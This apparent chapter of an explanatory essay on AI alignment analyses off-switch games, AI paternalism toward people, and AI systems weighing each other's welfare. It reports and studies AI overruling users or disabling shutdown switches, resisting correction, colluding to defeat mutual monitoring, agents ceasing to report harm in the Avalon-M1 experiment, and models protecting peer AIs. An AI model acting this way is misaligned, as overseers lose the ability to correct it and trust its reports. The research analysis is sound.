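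> from acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
>
> from waiting: 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting is therefore better as long as *e* is below 0.4. If Ruth never errs, waiting is worth 6, because she stops the operation exactly when it would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with any real doubt about its plan gains by leaving the decision to a perfectly rational person.

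The picture changes as the AI becomes more confident.

| AI's confidence that the operation is good | Acting at once | Waiting | The AI waits if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 − 10*e* | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |

In this example, the AI defers to Ruth only while it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. The more confident it becomes, the less likely it is to defer, even though its only goal is what is good for Ruth by her own standards. Once it is certain, it will go ahead without her if there is any chance that she is wrong.

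Making the AI ask first doesn't change this, if it can ignore the answer. Suppose it is 95 percent confident, believes that Ruth errs 10 percent of the time, and hears her refuse. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the operation is good falls only to

> (0.95 × 0.1) ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

Operating is still worth about +3.6, so the AI operates. If the AI had started with a probability of 0.6, her refusal would have lowered it to 0.14, and the AI would have stopped.

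A confident AI also gives much more weight to the risk that Ruth refuses a good operation than to the risk that she accepts a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked mainly with people who err at random, and less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions unrealistic and extends the result to any pattern of error. At a confidence of 0.95, an increase in the chance that Ruth refuses a good operation counts 19 times as much in the AI's calculation as an equal increase in the chance that she accepts a bad one.

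Overruling a person isn't always wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. A designer also can't just make the AI doubt everything. Suppose 95 percent confidence would be justified, but the designer has set the AI's confidence to 60 percent, and the person errs 30 percent of the time. The AI will wait for the person's decision and get 6.5 on average, when acting would have got it 9. Overconfidence loses about as much. If the AI is 95 percent confident when only 60 percent is justified, it will overrule a person who errs 10 percent of the time, and get 2 on average instead of 5.

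The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch, a limitation that matters more for a capable AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide by itself.

### Misplaced confidence

If the AI's confidence were always justified, and Ruth cared only about results, she would gain on average when it overruled her. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove something similar for a robot that receives an order at every step. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers from the orders what the person wants and does whatever serves that best. If the second robot has a correct model of the person, it never does worse on average than the first, and it does better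 unless the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only orders to do what it would have done anyway.

The result depends on the robot having the correct model. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

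Suppose Ruth refuses the operation because it requires a blood transfusion, which her religion forbids, but the AI models her as caring only about survival and comfort. Since the operation improves both, the AI can explain her refusal only as a mistake or as a wish to be worse off, and it will probably conclude that she is mistaken. Even if she keeps refusing, it has no way to learn the real reason.

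Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check whether its model of a person is complete. The robot obeys the first few orders (ten in their test) whether or not it agrees with them. For each order, it checks whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would have led it to do the same thing. With a complete model, they nearly always should, because almost any order fits some set of preferences. If they often don't, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. By the same reasoning, if Ruth refuses something and the AI can't explain why, it should doubt its model of her before it doubts her judgement. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience until models of people are much better.

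Carey (2017) extends the objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructing cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The robot's uncertainty protects people only if the programmers have put the right possibilities into the model, and people most need the off switch when the programmers haven't. He argues for systems that would still obey shutdown commands even if only one small, verified part of the program were correct.

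An AI may remain unsure what a person wants even if its model is correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses an AI that sees a person choose something that suits two different goals. Suppose one kind of patient wants only tablets, while another wants to avoid surgery and is equally happy to take tablets or do nothing. The AI starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, and the patient takes the tablets. Even if patients never err, the probability that this one wants only tablets rises only to 2/3. For the AI to learn more, it has to ask, or the patient has to choose with the AI's ignorance in mind, as the woman with the paperclips did.

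### Ruth, Omar and three ways to protect a choice

Uncertainty protects Ruth and Omar only until the AI becomes confident, so several writers would also make the fifth premise false. The simplest way is to give people's autonomy a value of its own. Suppose 10 points are at stake in Ruth's choice and the AI loses 2 points whenever it overrules someone. At a confidence of 0.95, it then waits for Ruth if *e* is below 0.25, instead of 0.05 without the penalty. But if her life is at stake and counts as 1,000 points, the threshold is only 0.052, so a fixed penalty protects people's choices when the stakes are low but hardly at all when their lives are at risk.

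If Omar's dive has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing him, the expected loss is half a point, so the AI leaves him alone. But if he plans a hundred such dives, the expected loss is nearly 50 points, and the AI can prevent all of it by destroying his equipment once, for a penalty of 2. It might even do so to protect his autonomy, since he can't make choices if he is dead. Some philosophers defend restricting a person's autonomy now to protect more of it later, as Mill did when he opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery. An AI that maximised people's power to reach their goals would reason the same way.

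Under a consent rule, the AI may act only with the person's permission. Combined with soft paternalism, the rule lets the AI check whether Ruth is delirious or believes that the operation kills half of all patients, when it kills one in fifty. It also lets the AI hold Omar back until he has heard that the guide line in the cave is broken. After that, the AI has to accept what they decide, which seems right in both cases.

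But an AI could interpret the rule too broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists justify some paternalism by what we would all agree to with suitable knowledge and motivation, such as brief interventions to prevent suicide. That helps with an unconscious patient, whom nobody can ask. But a confident AI would conclude that Ruth would agree if she were thinking clearly. It could also treat her refusal as evidence that she isn't competent, since it calculates that she is probably mistaken. The rule therefore has to require actual consent from anyone able to give it, and whoever assesses that ability has to look at how the person reasons, not at whether she agrees with the AI.

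The strictest reply is a limit that holds whatever the expected benefit. The AI may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if it is 99.99 percent sure and her life is at stake. Kantians defend such limits because overruling an adult treats her as a means to her own good. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, defends a related view, that the paternalist wrongs people by putting his judgement in place of theirs. On this view, an AI that operated on Ruth against her will would wrong her even if it was right about the operation.

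An other-regarding term is unlikely to produce a strict limit on paternalism. Dworkin argues that utilitarianism can't support the near-absolute ban that Mill wanted, and the same problem applies to an AI that adds up people's welfare. The AI could accept the ban as a rule of thumb, since people who overrule others often do more harm than good. But that reason gets weaker as the AI gets better at identifying the exceptions. The developer would have to add the limit separately and then check whether the AI had learned it.

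Dworkin thinks interference is justified in a significant range of cases, and a limit without exceptions would stop the car from keeping its controls away from the toddler. Any workable limit has to exempt children and people who can't decide for themselves. A limit with those exemptions and a real consent check still handles the cases of Ruth and Omar better than giving autonomy a weight in the reward does, but some people will die of mistakes that an AI could have prevented.

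### Autonomy and today's assistants

Researchers are already writing such rules for chatbots. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training a model to follow a written specification, includes the principle that the model should make the risks of a request clear to users "and then respect their choice". The principle covers only decisions that are the user's own, and it doesn't require help with harmful conduct. Omar's assistant would tell him about the broken line and then help him plan the dive. Ruth's assistant would explain what the operation could do for her, then help her write to the hospital.

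*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) looks at users in distress who compare themselves with others, blame their unhappiness on something they lack, and want the chatbot to agree that getting it would help. Agreeing may do harm, while overruling them undermines their autonomy and may drive them to try to get around the chatbot. The paper criticises developers for treating this as a choice between safety and autonomy, with little guidance on responses between the two.

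Sharma and colleagues' scheme for classifying Claude's replies includes some intermediate options. The model can ask what matters most to the user, say that the decision is theirs, or decline to decide. These replies leave the user in charge, but they can be evasive. If a patient asks which of two treatments works better, "it's your decision" doesn't help. Under the *SIGMA* principle, the model should give honest advice instead of hedging in a way that suits the model more than the user.

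Assistants that act without being told may also act on a wrong guess about what someone wants. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes DAWN, a system that infers people's motives from their everyday interactions and generates actions to suit them. Such a system might infer that Omar dives mainly to impress a friend, and book him a wine tasting instead. The paper notes that AI systems tend to sound authoritative, which hides how subjective their judgements are. It suggests letting users edit the system's proposals or give it an idea of their own to start from. Omar could then correct the guess about his friend before the system booked anything.

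*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI designed to help people flourish may resist what they say they want, and who may define flourishing: the individuals themselves, their communities, AI companies or democratic institutions. It also asks whom the makers of such a system would answer to if it failed. Ruth could complain about a surgeon who operated against her will, but if an AI did it, its developer could reply that the system had worked as designed and kept her alive.

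## Would altruistic AI systems side with each other against people?

The AI systems that served Nadia, Ruth and Omar each had an objective that counted one person. An AI in wide use will affect many people and deal with many other AI systems, including copies of itself, so someone has to decide which of them its other-regarding term counts. Premise 4 is that the objective counts the individuals we want it to.

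A reward term that includes other AI systems can give an AI a reason to favour them over people, and that reason gets stronger as their number grows. A term that covers only people avoids this, but an AI that learns to work closely with other AI systems may still pick up habits that leave people out. One recent experiment suggests how this could happen.

### The moral circle

An objective's moral circle is the set of individuals whose good it counts. In the orchard games, the term added up the other players' rewards, and those players were all artificial agents. A developer who reused that term unchanged would get an AI that counts the good of other AI systems but might not count the good of people, since people have no reward variable for it to read.

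Hewson's kindness formula adds up the rewards of every individual the AI knows of, which would presumably include other AI systems with reward functions. An objective can also cover too few individuals. *Colosseum* (2026), a set of experiments on collusion, told a coalition within a group to maximise the sum of its own members' rewards, although the whole group had a common objective. This is the basic formula with *w* = 1 for members of the coalition and a weight of zero for everyone else.

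In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that an AI that leaves people out of its circle of concern might be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. An AI that includes too much might spend resources on the "welfare" of teddy bears that could have gone to people. He thinks humans are born with rough detectors for their own species, which respond to faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people disagree about whether flies count. If an AI had a detector that responded to speech, a talking chatbot would presumably trigger it more strongly than a person who can't speak.

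Who a person cares about can also change. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may read a blog post, or notice that their friends care about bees, and start caring too. People also stop caring about others, partly because it feels better than sharing their distress. An AI with a sympathy reward could have the same incentive, because a person's suffering lowers its reward only while it counts that person among those it cares about. A developer can write a reward function that covers only people, but the AI may learn to care about a different group.

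### When the AI systems outnumber the people

Suppose a policy gives each of *N* AI systems +1 and costs each of *M* people 2. If everyone has the same weight, the total changes by

> *N* × 1 − *M* × 2

so an AI that maximises the total favours the policy whenever *N* is greater than 2*M*.

Suppose a town of 400 people shares a power supply with a data centre. Diverting electricity to the data centre benefits every AI system there by 1 and harms every resident by 2. With 700 AI systems, diverting it would lower total welfare by 100, so an AI that weights everyone's welfare equally leaves the electricity alone. With 1,000, diverting it would raise total welfare by 200, so the AI does it, even though the harm to each resident is the same as it would have been with 700.

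The number of residents changes slowly, but a developer can quickly start another 300 copies of a program. An AI with access to the data centre could do the same, and it would have a reason to, since every copy that does well adds to the total. Giving each AI system a lower weight only raises the number needed to match the town's combined weight. At a hundredth of a person's weight, that number is 80,000.

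The sum also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying an agent's whole reward by 100 leaves its behaviour unchanged, but makes its gains count 100 times as much if the sum uses that reward. Ten such agents would outweigh the town by 1,000 to 800. An AI system's raw reward is therefore not a usable measure of how much its good should count against a person's.

Averaging within each group would stop the AI systems from outweighing people just by being more numerous. The average AI system gains 1 and the average resident loses 2, so the policy fails however many copies are running. But averaging also gives two AI systems as much weight as eight billion people. If those two gained 3 each while every person on Earth lost 2, the policy would pass.

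### When would an AI report a colleague?

Many plans for keeping AI safe have one AI system check another and tell people what it finds. Suppose an AI reviews software that a second AI has written for a hospital's drug pumps, and discovers that the second AI has hidden a fault. A report would prevent an expected 6 units of harm to patients. The hospital would also shut the second AI down, and suppose the objective treats this as a loss of 4 to that AI. Leaving aside the effort of reporting, the reviewer's reward favours a report when

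> weight on people × harm prevented > weight on the colleague × the colleague's loss

| Weight on people | Weight on the colleague | Harm prevented, weighted | Colleague's loss, weighted | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No reason either way |

With no human term, harm to patients has no weight in the reviewer's reward, however many are at risk, so the reviewer has no reason to report. It can also stay silent without any regard for its colleague. In the last row, the slightest drawback to reporting, such as a minute's delay to its own work, is enough to keep it silent. Silence alone therefore can't show that one AI system cares about another.

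The number of copies also matters. If the second AI is one of 1,000 copies and the hospital would withdraw them all, a reviewer with equal weights compares 6 units of harm with a loss of 4,000, so it would not report any fault short of a disaster.

The hospital can reduce the harm that a report does to the second AI. If it repaired the fault and left that AI running, the AI's loss might be only 0.5, and even the reviewer in the second row would report. This works only if the reviewer gives people some weight.

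### Does training in cooperation also train collusion?

Collusion usually means secret cooperation at the expense of others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, even when the systems never had competing interests.

Whether cooperation is good depends on how it affects those outside it. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma from the worked example are two shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. The shops get 3 each if both keep prices high and 1 each if both cut them. If each shop gives the other's payoff a weight of *w* = 1, keeping prices high becomes the dominant strategy. But if high prices at both shops cost customers 6 in total and low prices cost them nothing, the other-regarding term resolves the shops' dilemma while lowering the combined payoff of shops and customers from 2 to 0.

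Dafoe and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, put exclusion and collusion first among the possible downsides of AI that cooperates better. Better cooperation helps those who cooperate but can harm anyone they leave out. Criminals benefit from being able to trust each other, and bidders at an auction can fix the price. Societies therefore forbid some cooperation, such as sharing answers in an exam. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose ability to work together also lets some of them work against the rest.

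This would be a serious problem where AI systems are used to check each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that such checks rely on the systems having different objectives, so collusion immediately undermines the checks. It also mentions inequity aversion and influence rewards, both familiar from Cleanup and Harvest, as dispositions that can improve cooperation. A developer who makes two AI systems care about each other to prevent conflict may therefore make each a worse check on the other.

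AI systems can also collude without any regard for each other. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and according to research cited in the same work, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. The algorithms presumably pursued only profit. Two AI systems that review each other every day might each avoid reporting the other so as not to be reported in return. Copies of one model could cooperate even in a single encounter, if each reasons that the other will choose as it does.

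Collusion may also be hard to stop once it starts. Cahyono (2026) found in *Sticky Collusion* that language models often kept colluding after they were no longer rewarded for it. Still, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that most work on AI collusion is speculative or covers only simple settings. It also mentions the researcher Eric Drexler's view that developers can easily avoid collusion by restricting how AI systems communicate and what they learn from. Few people have tested whether the checking schemes would work.

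### Three replies

A developer can write the other-regarding term so that it counts only people. The welfare of a thousand AI copies then has no weight against that of the town, and an AI reviewer has no reason in its objective to spare another AI. This addresses the concern that AI systems could outweigh people by number, but it doesn't cover what the AI learns from the rest of its training, which may include working in teams for rewards that have no term for people.

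Another reply is that AI systems can share a score without caring about each other. Two removal men who get paid when the piano is upstairs both want it there, but either would be happy with a different partner. Likewise, when AI systems share a score, losing a colleague matters to an agent only if the score falls, so the reward gives it little reason to protect a colleague once the job is done. However, the reward gives it no reason to protect people either, and an agent can keep quiet about harm to people without caring about its colleague.

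The most hopeful reply is that AI systems' cooperative skill will extend to people. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill improve overall welfare. They argue that cooperation directly helps those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. When everyone gets better at threatening or deceiving, the gains partly cancel out, but gains in cooperation add up. Larger cooperative groups also seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones, from the first multicellular organisms to modern states. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) adds that AI systems that cooperate well should be better at joining forces against a power-seeking AI.

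The hypothesis's weak point is its condition that the gains be widely shared. If AI systems become much better at cooperating with each other while people stay as they are, people could be excluded. Improvements in threatening and deceiving wouldn't cancel out, because only the AI systems would have improved. Dafoe and colleagues treat the conditions under which the hypothesis holds as an open question.

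### A company made of copies

The most relevant evidence so far comes from *Avalon-M1*, in which Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as a small company. One copy acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight other copies as specialists. The copies shared files and talked on a message board. They worked on tasks from 147 training environments, in areas such as software, finance and science, under a time limit that grew from two hours to just over five.

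After each task, the researchers trained every agent on the sum of all the agents' rewards, without estimating each one's contribution. A colleague's points therefore counted as much as an agent's own, which is formally the basic formula with *w* = 1. But the points measured progress on the task, not colleagues' welfare. The chief executive could fire specialists, and doing so lowered the total reward only if the work suffered or the company was left with too few staff, which carried a penalty.

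Over 200 steps of training, the share of teams in which a specialist's written reasoning included planning or offering to help a teammate rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent. The agents may have grown more concerned for their colleagues, but helping also raised the shared score, so the researchers' tests outside the training tasks are better evidence of their motives. The researchers ran these tests on ten versions of the model, saved between step 50 and step 200.

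In a public goods game without punishment, the agents gave about half of their money to the common pot at training step 50 and 81 percent at step 100. Contributions then fell to 31 percent at step 150 and returned to about half by the end of training. The later versions started each game generously but stopped giving as the game went on. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71 percent of games, compared with 23 percent at step 100. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training.

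The result was similar in the stag hunt, where at least six of the eight players had to hunt the stag together to succeed, while anyone who chose a hare was sure of a small payoff. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent. In their reasoning, the agents wrote more often about the safety of the hare and about not being able to rely on the others, but they didn't use more selfish language.

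These results are hard to reconcile with a growing regard for other players. An agent that valued the others' payoffs would have a reason to contribute even in the last round, and to join a hunt that might need a sixth hunter. The model seems to have learned to cooperate when doing so raises its own payoff or when others enforce it. Other results do suggest some regard for others. In a survival game where two of eight crew members had to give up their places so that the rest had enough air, enough agents did so in all 270 runs up to step 190, though the arrangement failed in 2 of 30 runs at step 200.

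The agents didn't become more hostile to outsiders either. In a game between two teams, the share of tokens they spent on harming the other team fell from 56 percent to about 2 percent, then rose to between 10 and 12 percent. They kept more tokens for themselves and gave more to their own team, but the share they gave to a pool that would have benefited everyone never exceeded 1 percent.

### Refusing without reporting

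Zarov and colleagues also put the agents in three simulated situations where they could do something harmful or tell people about it. Each version of the model went through every situation 30 times.

| Situation | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Lowest later level | Reporting at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | No agent did | All runs | At most 7% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
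| Engineers had to sign a doctored safety report | At least 99% refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% | 53% |
| Other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% of runs | 0% of runs |

The model almost always refused to do harm at every stage of training. Its reporting to people fell and stayed lower in the first and third situations. In the second, reporting fell and then recovered, and the net change over training wasn't statistically significant.

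The agents mostly still recognised that something was wrong. In the cyberattack situation, they considered alerting the people in charge in at least 97 percent of runs up to step 180, but hardly ever did so in the later versions. At step 200, the share that even considered it dropped to 70 percent. (The other agents in the last three of these tests came from a different version of the model, so the pressure to join wasn't exactly the same as before.)

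An agent can refuse to do harm by following a rule about its own conduct, even if it gives no weight to anyone's welfare. To report harm done by others, it needs either a second rule or some concern for the victims. An agent with only the first rule and no such concern would behave roughly as the later versions did. It would refuse to do harm itself but carry on with its work without reporting others, since a report takes time and gains it nothing.

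Zarov and colleagues suggest something close to this. They call the pattern insularity, and suspect it arose because nothing in training rewarded the agents for contacting anyone outside the company. They plan to try rewarding reports to outsiders. Another option would be an other-regarding term that counts people. This has an advantage over a flat bonus for each report, which could teach an agent to report things that never happened.

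However, the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The researchers lacked the computing power to train a matching model as a single agent on the same tasks, so any long course of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. They cite earlier work in which single agents also reported wrongdoing less when their tasks were more complex or they had other options. The first version they tested had already been trained for 50 steps, so the results don't show how the model behaved before collective reward. All the versions also come from a single training run.

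Even if collective reward did cause the silence, it rewarded finishing tasks, not anyone's welfare, so the experiment can't show that AI systems trained to care about each other would protect each other from people. It does suggest that a team of AI systems can leave people uninformed because nothing in its training made telling them worthwhile. That problem is less dramatic than AI systems protecting each other from people, but it may be more likely in practice.

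### Two warnings from 2026

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that eight leading models disobeyed their users to protect another AI system, though nobody had asked them to protect it, and did so more for systems that had been cooperative. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and, according to Zarov and colleagues, none of them alerted a human.

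Neither study shows whether an other-regarding reward would make AI systems side with each other, because neither compared models trained with such a reward to models trained without one. The protective models may have learned loyalty from human writing, or extended a rule against causing harm to cover other AI systems, as *im sorry hal i cant say that* (2026), a post on a Duke University website, suggests.

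A little more is known about the training behind the teamwork in the attack. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and encourages them to achieve objectives together. That sounds more like the Avalon company's shared score than a reward for another agent's good. To learn what a reward term for AI systems adds, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it, then compare how often they reported each other.

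### Choosing the weights

A reward term that covers only people avoids both the problem of numbers and the reviewer's divided loyalty. But an AI with only this term would shut down a million other AI systems to spare one person a moment's annoyance. That would be terrible if those systems can suffer, though harmless if they are just tools.

A people-first rule would let the good of AI systems decide only between options that are equally good for people. Two options are rarely equal for everyone, so the rule would nearly always lead to the same choices as the people-only term. A cap on how much the combined gains of all AI systems can count would make more of a difference. If the cap were 10, no number of copies could outweigh the town's loss of 800, but they could still outweigh a loss of 2 each for four people. The developer would also have to limit what any one person may lose.

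The third option is to count AI systems if they have welfare. This is the right principle, since leaving out beings that have welfare is one of the two errors Byrnes describes. But nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system has welfare, or how much. If the developer puts the chance at 1 percent and weights each system accordingly, the combined weight of 80,000 copies can again equal the town's. Some of the evidence would come from what AI systems say about themselves, and an AI whose objective might count other AI systems has an incentive to influence the answer.

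For AI systems that check other AI systems, the people-only term seems the best choice for now, because a reviewer's reason to report then doesn't depend on whether the AI it reviews has welfare, which is still unknown. People can still protect AI systems that might have welfare by making rules about how anyone may use them or shut them down, without asking AI systems to weigh each other's interests against the public's. If good evidence of AI welfare turned up, developers could change the term to count AI systems too. But an AI that counted only people might resist the change, since it could make people worse off.
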